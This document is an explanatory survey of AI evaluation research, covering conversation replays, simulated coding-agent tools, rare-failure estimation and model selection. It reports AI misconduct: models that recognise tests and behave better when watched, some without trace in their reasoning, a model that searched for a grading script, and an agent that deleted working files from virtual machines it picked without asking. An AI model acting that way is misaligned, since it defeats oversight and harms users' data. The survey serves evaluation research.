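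The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that any such behaviour occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least 10 times. The conclusion also assumes that the audit notices every behaviour that appears 10 times, and the only evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking.

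### Whether the model recognises a test

A language model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that suppressing this recognition increased covert harmful behaviour, while inducing it reduced such behaviour.

 According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some models even searched for the grading script during a test.

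Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked them whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. They also had a monitor read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for any mention of how someone might grade or oversee it.

| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
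|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Conventional evaluations | 99–100% | 0.8–76% |

The copies relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations they misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

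These results are strong evidence that replays look much more like ordinary use than conventional evaluations do. They don't rule out that a model could tell a replay from a live conversation, because the researchers asked a different question. Most replays are mundane, so the averages are weak evidence about the few in which a model has something to gain by misbehaving.

Monitoring the chain of thought can miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an examination of the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that found the model recognised tests and changed its behaviour without any trace in its reasoning. Test recognition also makes good results harder to interpret. Transformer, a news site, quotes Apollo's view that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests are not substantial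 evidence about the model's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often.

Replays are one of several remedies. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* also lists limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes altering a model's internal activity during a test so that the model acts as if it were in real use. This could help test models in dangerous situations that seldom occur in past conversations.

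### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as running a program or editing a file, and each result depends on the state of the computer at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had four aids:

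- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

A language model judge compared pairs of runs that continued from the same point, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

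Simulated runs can have the wrong misbehaviour rates even if a judge can't tell them from real ones. Replaying GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself is a better check, and it gave rates close to the real ones. But the original run helps most when the new model acts much like the old one. If the new model does something different, such as searching for a password, the simulator has to generate more of the response without the original run to draw on.

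The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it chose three others without asking and removed working files from them. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the predecessor's tasks.

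OpenAI has continued to use the method. The analyst firm Futurum reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Public conversations as a substitute

OpenAI produced these accuracy figures from private conversations, so outsiders can't check them. An outside tester could instead replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older ChatGPT models.

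Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, with each of three models. The resulting estimates of how often the models would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, just as they usually can't see private conversations. Hiding the chain of thought from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain.

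*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is precise enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to decide whether a rate is acceptable. Errors were far larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

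Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four companies and used an OpenAI model to judge the replies. The resulting ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios (rank correlation 0.97 across the 11 models in both rankings). They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out the bias.

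### What replays can miss

People may use a new model differently from the old one. If the new model can work alone for hours, people will give it longer tasks, which will be rare in the old conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents that led it to pause internal use of a long-running model. The company concluded that evaluations should match real tasks in length as well as in kind. Replaying single replies from older, shorter conversations does not meet that standard.

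Grader errors matter most for rare behaviours. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will report about 19 cases per 100,000. The check after release uses the same grader, so the forecast and the measured rate could agree at 19 even though the true rate is 10. People should therefore read a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies.

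Some graders also rely on the chain of thought to detect deception. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall in measured deception could therefore mean that the model deceives less or that the grader misses more of its deception.

Finally, a replay can't measure failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Estimating rates this low requires other methods, such as importance sampling.

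## Estimating language-model failures too rare to observe

Replaying conversations can't show how often a failure occurs if it is too rare to appear in the sample. To estimate its rate, researchers need more information than a count of failures.

### Two probabilities

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a different reply each time. Let p(x) be the chance that a reply to the query x is a failure. The failure probability over all queries is the average of p(x) over the deployment distribution:

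P = average of p(x) over queries x

These two probabilities measure different things. Suppose P is one in a million for two models. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every query. The second always fails on one query in a million and never fails on the others. Each fails about 100 times in 100 million queries. But a user who wants the first model to fail has to repeat a query about a million times, while anyone who finds a bad query for the second can make it fail every time.

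The two models also need different tests. A tester could study the first by generating many replies to one query. She needs many different queries to study the second, and she would learn nothing new by repeating the same thousand.

Much of this research starts from Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes their work as estimating how often a random input makes one chosen token the model's most likely next token. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes one at a time.) Wu and Hilton use importance sampling, with gradients or a random walk to find inputs that favour the chosen token. Only the input is random, because the model always picks its most likely token. Real failures usually take more than one token and also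 depend on randomness in the model's reply.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest p(x) among many queries from a much smaller test. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect m test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Measure p(x) for each one, even if the model did not fail.
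3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

The fitted line is

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast score of the worst of n queries, which converts back to a probability:

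ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

pₙ = exp(−e^(−ψₙ))

In the paper, the first formula has −b instead of +b, which does not follow from the line before it. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

On this line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table.

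| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 0.00000011 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 12 | 0.0000061 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 0.00012 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 0.0012 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 5.06 | 0.0063 |

The test would almost certainly contain no failures, but the forecast is that some query among a million will fail about once in 160 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the few scores that determine the line. If −ln p in the second row were 11 instead of 12, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 0.0012 to 0.0055.

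A few hundred generated replies are too few to measure a probability of 0.00000011. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to the reply's tokens. This calculation is fast and exact, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful content.

The researchers tested the forecasts on queries about 19 dangerous substances, using four models from Anthropic. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 further queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

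The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores.

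Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

The probability of at least one failure during deployment can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. For example, ten million queries that each have a one-in-ten-million chance of failure will produce at least one failure 63% of the time. Forecasts of this probability from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

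In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but this method can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 500. The 100,000 replies needed to test 1,000 queries 100 times each could instead test 100,000 different queries once, so this method saves little computation if a team only wants the overall failure rate. It is more useful for predicting whether some query will fail repeatedly.

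Jones and colleagues also made forecasts for ordinary use. Developers often give a model standing instructions, for example to act as a health assistant, and some instructions may make it more likely to choose a harmful action. The researchers measured this with multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding a shutdown. For cases where no test instruction had made the harmful answer the more likely one, they forecast how many of the remaining instructions would. The average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the bell curve. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act.

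The largest extrapolation in these experiments was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, because this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and they have no evidence that the line stays straight that far.

### Tilting the distribution of replies

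The remaining methods are from 2026. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt techniques from statistical physics to estimate how often rare replies to one fixed query occur. The tester supplies the query and a score φ(y) that measures how unusual a reply y is. If p(y) is the model's probability of writing y, the method samples from a tilted distribution

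p_s(y) = p(y) e^(sφ(y)) / Z(s)

where s sets the strength of the tilt and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With s = 0 this is the original model, and a larger s makes high-scoring replies more common.

Sampling from this distribution works as follows:

1. Start with an ordinary reply.
2. Cut it at a random point and have the model write the rest again.
3. If the new reply scores at least as high, keep it. If it scores lower by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−sΔ), and otherwise go back to the old reply.
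4. Repeat many thousands of times, increasing s in stages.
5. Pool the replies from all the stages and weight them to recover their frequencies under the original model.

If α_k is the share of the pool that comes from the stage with tilt s_k, the weight of a reply is

w(y) = 1 / Σ α_k e^(s_k φ(y)) / Z(s_k), with the sum taken over all stages before dividing

The values of Z are unknown, but each equals an average that can be estimated from the same pooled replies, so a program can solve for all of them together. Because the model's own probability p(y) cancels out of the weight, an outside tester needs only the replies, provided the company's interface lets her continue a partly written one.

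Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They gave it one opening about a rhinoceros and estimated how often the next 100 tokens would be very hard to read. For comparison, they generated 4.2 million ordinary replies, which took about as many tokens as the tilted method.

The tilted method estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than the researchers could estimate from the ordinary replies, so they could not use those replies to check these low estimates. They instead compared the full runs with runs half as long. Some estimates for the rarest scores differed between the two by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. The researchers conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

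The method also produces examples of the rare replies. Many of the least readable replies repeated one syllable dozens of times, although the model assigned them fairly high probability. A developer could filter them by counting repeated tokens, which takes less compute than scoring every finished reply for readability.

### Learning a score for closeness to failure

Subset simulation also needs a score for how close a case is to failure. Engineers can measure the distance between two cars, but there is no obvious distance between a harmless reply and a harmful one. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn the score from labelled examples:

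1. Collect replies labelled as failures or as normal.
2. Convert each reply into a list of numbers. For language models, they took these from inside Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe.
3. Choose a rule that turns each list into a single score, such as its position along the direction in which the lists vary most.
4. Run subset simulation on the score, setting each threshold so that about 10% of cases pass.
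5. Correct for the difference between scoring above the final threshold and being a failure.

The correction is

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score high. If 2 in 10,000 cases score high, with 60% precision and 75% recall, the estimated failure rate is 0.0002 × 0.60/0.75, or 1.6 in 10,000.

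Wang and colleagues first checked SCARCE on a classifier of handwritten digits. They made a million random alterations to each of 100 images and found that the classifier got an average of 0.403% wrong. The five best scoring rules gave average estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. This is good evidence that the estimates are accurate, but weak evidence about rare failures, because an error rate of 0.4% is easy to measure by counting. SCARCE also used at least 660,000 queries per image, about two thirds of the million used for counting.

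For language models, they estimated how often a reply from Llama-3.1-8B would violate a safety policy when a fraction η of users are attackers. They approximated this as

P(failure) ≈ η × P(failure | attack)

With the best scoring rule, estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this comparison can't establish that the method is accurate to 2.6%.

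The failure rates in this experiment were low only because the researchers multiplied by a small η. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, so a tester could instead count the successes and multiply by η. The experiment doesn't show that SCARCE can estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has seen, and the method needs labelled failures to start.

Results also depended heavily on the scoring rule and the correction. One rule that was among the best on digits had an average error of 57% on language models, and another had an error of about 4,000%. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack but kept the precision and recall measured on the old one, the estimate was about 42% too low. Remeasuring both reduced the error to 2.9%, but this requires labelled examples of the new attack.

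Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions about the sampling, the estimate has a probability of at most δ of being 1/δ or more times the true probability. At 95% confidence, the estimate could still be almost twenty times too high. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the more dangerous error.

### Sampling from an altered model

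Yang and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model fails on one fixed query. They sample from a copy of the model that they train to fail more often, with a procedure they call Iterative Unalignment. The tester needs the model's weights, a yes-or-no definition of failure, and a surrogate S, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as failures become more likely. If the failure is writing a certain word, for example, S can be the average log-probability of that word across positions.

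1. Generate 128 replies from the altered copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Adjust the copy's weights to increase S − λR, where R measures how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original's.
3. Raise λ if the importance weights vary too much, and lower it if they vary little.
4. Repeat the first three steps 300 times.
5. Generate N fresh replies from the final copy and calculate the estimate.

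In the last step, each failing reply y gets the usual importance weight p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the reply's probability under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the copy.

A high failure rate in the copy is not enough. If r is that rate, the relative variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² is zero if the copy makes every failing reply more likely by the same factor, and grows as the factors become more uneven. With r = 0.3 and χ² = 0, a 10% error takes about 230 replies. With χ² = 10, it takes about 3,600. The term λR is meant to stop the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail.

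To check such estimates, the researchers needed rare events with known probabilities. They mostly used the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token it could write next. Adding up the chosen token's probabilities until it first appears or the reply ends, then averaging these sums over many ordinary replies, gives the probability that a reply contains the token, even if none of the sampled replies do. With about a million replies, this method measured probabilities near one in a billion to within about 1%. Counting the replies that contain the token would take about 100 billion replies to get within 10%.

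The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters), using 60 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million. Once the method was trained, 128 replies were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For 50-token replies with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, it took about 1,100 replies to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Including training, the method used about 950 times less compute than plain sampling.

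The method's advantage over plain sampling was smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, it was at most 11 times as efficient, and for fairly common events it was less efficient than plain sampling. Gemma-2, a larger model with 2.6 billion parameters, needed about four times as many replies as GPT-2 for the same accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with tilted sampling on five tokens. For each token, the table gives the number of replies per 100 million that contain it.

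| Known value | Tilted sampling | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| 61,594 | 60,048 | 61,927 |
| 1,146 | 740 | 748 |
| 178 | 0 | 242 |
| 11.8 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 1.3 |

Tilted sampling never produced the three rarest tokens, and the researchers warn that its usual convergence checks can pass even when this happens. A tester who relied on those checks might report that the failure never occurs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to tilted sampling, because tilted sampling was run with only 128,000 replies per token, while Dorman and colleagues used about 8 million per score. Nobody tuned the tilt for each token, either.

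All these tests used a surrogate that closely matched the event. Real failures are harder to describe with a smooth quantity. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command as the surrogate, since the failure can't happen without that command. In a small experiment, estimates became less accurate as the surrogate matched the event less closely.

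### What each method assumes

| Method | Probability estimated | What the tester needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail extrapolation | Failure among many queries | Test queries and p(x) for each | The tail keeps its shape |
| Tilted sampling | Failure in replies to one query | Replies and a score | Small changes to replies lead to every kind of failure |
| SCARCE | Failure among all queries, for an assumed share of attackers | Labelled failures | New failures resemble the labelled ones |
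| Iterative Unalignment | Failure in replies to one query | Model weights and a surrogate | The altered model reaches every way of failing |

Dorman and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of estimate. A tester would measure p(x) for a few queries with a rare-event method, then extrapolate to many queries as Jones and colleagues do. The extrapolation could then use the probability of the failure itself instead of the probability of one specific wording. Training time is a serious obstacle if each query needs its own altered model. Training one altered version of Gemma-2 took 45 minutes on a single processor for replies of only ten tokens, so 1,000 queries would take about a month.

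A team can partly check the shape of the tail before release by making a forecast from 1,000 past queries and comparing it with the measured failure probabilities of another 100,000. Agreement would support the forecast up to that scale, but a rare type of query could still make it wrong at larger scales. Suppose one query in a million has a 50% chance of causing a failure. A sample of 100,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such queries, but 100 million queries would contain about 100 of them, which would cause about 50 failures.

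It is harder to check whether the test queries resemble real ones. The team can compare them with recent conversations, but, as with deployment simulation, people may use the new model differently. Attackers will also change their queries in response to what works. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under either kind of change.

No test can confirm that an altered model produces every kind of failure. Yang and colleagues point out that the importance weights can look stable because the replies with the largest weights never appeared. However, a team can check the altered model against known failures. If the estimate is μ̂ and the altered model fails at a rate r, its failing replies should have an average weight of about μ̂/r. The team can take a failing reply found another way, such as by human testers, and calculate its weight, p(y)/q(y). A weight thousands of times larger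 than μ̂/r suggests that the altered model rarely fails in that way and that the estimate is too low. A weight near μ̂/r is less informative, because there may be other kinds of failure that the testers haven't found and that don't appear in the altered model's replies.

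## Choosing among equally accurate models

A team that trains 20 copies of a model will often find that their held-out scores are too close to separate, but which one it deploys still affects individual people. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) points out that if a model is wrong on 10% of cases, another model with nearly the same error rate can disagree with it on up to 20%, because the two may be wrong about entirely different cases. In a screening programme with 10,000 patients a year, up to 2,000 decisions could depend on which model the team happened to pick.

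Stress tests can inform the choice, but they produce several numbers for each model, so the team needs a rule for turning those numbers into a decision.

### Four selection rules

- Pass or fail: reject every model that violates a requirement.
- Worst subgroup: choose the model with the best result in the group where it does worst.
- Weighted sum: give each measurement a weight and add them up.
- Expected cost: estimate how much harm each kind of error does, and choose the model with the lowest total.

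Suppose the eye-screening programme has three models that score the same on held-out hospital photographs, and has measured how well each one performs in the community clinics. We assume for now that the figures are exact.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease caught (at least 85% required) | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| Healthy patients cleared (at least 88%) | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| Disease caught in the worst group (at least 80%) | 79% | 82% | 87% |
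| Decisions unchanged on the other camera (at least 95%) | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Average of the four | 89.5 | 89.75 | 89.5 |
| Cost per year, in unnecessary referrals | 1,990 | 3,230 | 3,460 |

Only model B meets every requirement, but C has the best worst-group performance and A has the lowest cost. The cost row assumes 1,000 patients with disease and 9,000 without, and counts one missed case as equal to 20 unnecessary referrals. Model A misses 50 cases and causes 990 unnecessary referrals, so its cost is 50 × 20 + 990 = 1,990.

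The weighted sum can favour any of the three models. B scores highest by a narrow margin with equal weights, A scores highest if the programme doubles the weight on disease caught, and C scores highest if it doubles the weight on the worst group. These weights are hard to justify because they have no natural unit. Doctors can at least debate how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed case, and they may not need an exact answer. A does less harm than B whenever a missed case is worse than 4.5 unnecessary referrals.

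Expected cost doesn't account for who is harmed, while a pass-or-fail rule can make the choice depend on a tiny difference. Suppose the models perform worst on patients over 75, who make up 100 of the 1,000 patients with disease. Model A misses 21 of them and model B misses 18. Choosing B would prevent three missed cases in this group but add 83 among everyone else. The programme shouldn't lower its threshold after seeing the results, but it could use A only for younger patients and keep using human graders for the older ones.

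A sensible compromise is to reject models that violate essential requirements, then choose the cheapest of the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, used a similar two-step rule to choose among versions of a model saved during a single training run. They kept the versions within half a percentage point of the best validation accuracy, then chose the one whose stated probabilities best matched the outcomes. Over 360 runs, this slightly improved the match between probabilities and outcomes on data from a new source. Accuracy on that data rose by 0.21 points, but the interval (−0.06 to 0.50) included zero.

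The first step matters because ranking by calibration alone can select a useless model. When the researchers ranked versions of models for one dataset this way, they chose the untrained starting version in about 95% of runs, and its accuracy was around 2%. A model can be well calibrated if its confidence and accuracy are both low.

Choosing the model that performs best on its worst subgroup requires knowing which subgroup each example belongs to. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that selecting by accuracy on the class the model recognises worst, which needs only the ordinary labels, was a surprisingly effective substitute. They also found that better accuracy in the worst group can come with lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of the model's alarms are correct. A team that selects on the worst group should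 therefore check false alarms too.

### How selection spoils a test

Test results depend partly on luck, so choosing the highest result favours lucky models. Suppose the programme tests 20 copies on 300 patients with disease, and every copy truly catches 90%. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/300), or 1.7 percentage points. If the copies' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average appear to catch about 93%. Real copies make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

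Selection can also let a bad model through. The programme accepts a model only if the whole 95% interval for sensitivity lies above 85%. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. With 20 such models and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that it is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly tied. Equally accurate models are nearly tied on the held-out test by definition, and often on stress tests too. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a correction that works even when the candidates' results are correlated, as they are when all the copies grade the same patients. But *Valuing Winners* reports that some other corrections make the winner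 look worse than it is. Testing the winner on fresh cases avoids the problem, if the team can get them.

Reusing a test suite causes a different problem, because the team changes the training after each failure and the model gradually becomes good at that suite in particular. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, using ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially damaged photographs. Developers had raised their scores on ImageNet-C by training on altered pictures, and to keep the test fair they left its kinds of damage out of the training.

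Keeping the test's kinds of damage out of training is not enough, because the training pictures may still contain something similar. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect much like motion blur, and models trained on such pictures did much better on motion blur without having seen it. Mintun and colleagues then built a second suite from kinds of damage that look unlike those in the first. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the second suite, although some still beat ordinary training.

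A team can limit both problems as follows:

1. Write down the selection rule and the number of candidates before testing.
2. Choose the winner on one set of stress tests, then test it once on a second set that nobody has used. The second set should include new kinds of difficulty as well as new cases.
3. If the winner fails and the team changes the model in response, treat the second set as used and collect a third.
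4. Report the average, spread and worst result across seeds alongside the winner's result.

The fourth step shows how likely a retrained model is to pass. If only one copy in 20 passes, the next retrained model will probably fail.

The eye programme would have to photograph another 3,000 people to get a second set with 300 diseased patients. It could instead choose among the models using data that are easier to get, such as hospital photographs altered to resemble the new camera's, and save the community patients for the final test. The choice would be less reliable, but the test of the chosen model would still be fair.

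### Using what experts know

Experts can often say that an answer is wrong without seeing any test data. Some of this knowledge concerns causes, which a causal graph can record, but much of it is simpler:

- Monotonic effects: with everything else equal, a higher creatinine level should not lower the predicted risk of kidney injury.
- Physical laws: a predicted stopping distance must never be shorter than the car's speed and brakes allow.
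- Dose limits: a model that suggests drug doses must never exceed the maximum for the patient's weight.
- Excluded features: the hour at which a nurse drew blood should not affect the diagnosis.

The team can use such knowledge to choose between models. It might raise the creatinine value in each patient's record, count how often the predicted risk falls, and prefer the model for which this happens least often. Alternatively, it can build the knowledge in as a constraint. Some kinds of model can be built so that their output never falls as a chosen input rises, and a few lines of code can block any dose above the limit.

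A constraint of this kind holds for every input, not only the ones tested. But even when excessive doses are blocked, the remaining doses can still be wrong, so the team should also count how often the block takes effect. The experts' rule must also be correct. For example, very low and very high potassium are both dangerous, so forcing predicted risk to rise steadily with potassium would introduce errors.

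Excluding a feature can be difficult. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports an experiment with the kidney-injury model, whose predictions had changed when the researchers shifted patients' records to other times of day. In these records, injury is about equally common at all times of day, but it accompanies 5 to 6% of the creatinine samples taken between midnight and noon and about 9% of those taken between noon and midnight.

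The researchers retrained the model without the timestamp. It scored 36.8 on held-out data, compared with 34.6 to 36.6 for the 15 copies that had the timestamp, so removing it did not measurably reduce accuracy. But they could still recover the time of day from the model's internal state with 85% accuracy, because other inputs, probably including the pattern of blood tests, reveal it. This was one preliminary run, and they don't report whether the new model was more stable when they shifted the records. A team that deletes a feature should therefore repeat the stress test that raised the concern.

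### When a constraint costs accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues argue that when the problem is underspecification, adding a constraint should not reduce held-out accuracy. If C is the set of models that satisfy the constraint, its cost is

cost = (lowest R(f) among models in C) − R_min

If at least one model in the near-optimal set satisfies the constraint, imposing the constraint lowers the best achievable accuracy by at most ε, which the team already considers negligible. The formula doesn't guarantee that the training procedure will find such a model.

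Excluding a feature lowers accuracy more when the feature provides information that the other inputs lack. A doctor who marks a mole with ink may know something about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. Suppose the best model that uses ink scores 94% on held-out pictures and the best one that ignores it scores 90%. In a clinic where nobody marks moles, the model that uses ink loses this advantage and may do worse than the one that ignores it.

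A constraint reduces accuracy in use if the experts are wrong, or if the excluded feature would have remained informative. For example, a hospital that never changes its blood-test routine might lose useful warnings by excluding information about that routine from the model. The team can check for a trade-off by training several copies of the model with and without the constraint and comparing their held-out scores. If the constraint lowers the scores, the team has to decide whether the lost information will be available in the application and mean the same thing there.

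### Selecting one model or averaging many

A team can average the predictions of all the copies instead of choosing one. This usually improves held-out accuracy, because the copies' individual mistakes partly cancel. It may help less on a stress test, since the average will still respond to surgical ink if most copies do.

D'Amour and colleagues compared averages of up to 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers with the best single copy on each test. The more the copies' results varied, the more copies the average needed to match the best one. On pixelated pictures, where the copies differed by far more than chance could explain, even the average of all 50 did not beat the best copy.

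The two approaches are compatible. D'Amour and colleagues suggest averaging only models that satisfy the requirements. The team must then test the combination, because it can fail a test that every member passes. In the worst case, three models that each miss 15% of diseased patients could miss 22.5% by majority vote, if every missed patient is missed by exactly two of them. Voting usually helps, however. Averaging predictions also requires running every model on every case. Some methods avoid this by averaging the models' parameters to make a single model.

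### Choosing for a place with no data

A manufacturer may have to choose a model for hospitals from which it has no data. Researchers study this problem as domain generalization, in which a model learns from several sources, called domains, and has to work on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three rules for choosing a model, using nine training methods and seven image datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in the new domain for ordinary training, which minimises the average error.

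| How they chose the model | Accuracy in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Best score on held-out data from all the training domains | 67.0% |
| Best average score when leaving out each training domain in turn | 63.8% |
| Best score on validation data from the new domain itself | 68.9% |

Leaving out a domain scores 3.2 points below the first rule, which is surprising because it imitates the move to a new domain. But about 2.5 of those points come from one artificial dataset of coloured digits, and the average difference on the other six datasets is less than a point.

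Under all three rules, no specialised training method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The researchers repeated the study three times with new random choices so that a lucky search would not decide the ranking. They conclude that a training method is incomplete until its developers specify how to select a model.

They included the third rule only as a reference, because it uses data that the benchmark is supposed to hide. Others still tune on such data. *PEER pressure* (2025) does so, following earlier work, but also reports results with validation sets that exclude the new domain.

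Later work has not found a dependable alternative to the first rule. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tests a rule for choosing among 64 training configurations. The rule keeps the 16 with the best ordinary held-out scores, then picks the one whose accuracy is highest and most even across left-out domains. Zaveri developed the rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on 14 new domains from two other datasets.

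The average gain over ordinary held-out selection was 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.69 to 0.96. All 14 chosen configurations looked more robust on the training domains, but only five did better in the new one. In 11 of the 14 cases, the training seed determined which configuration won. A possible reason, Zaveri suggests, is that models trained with a domain left out learn from fewer domains than the final model, so the best settings for them may differ.

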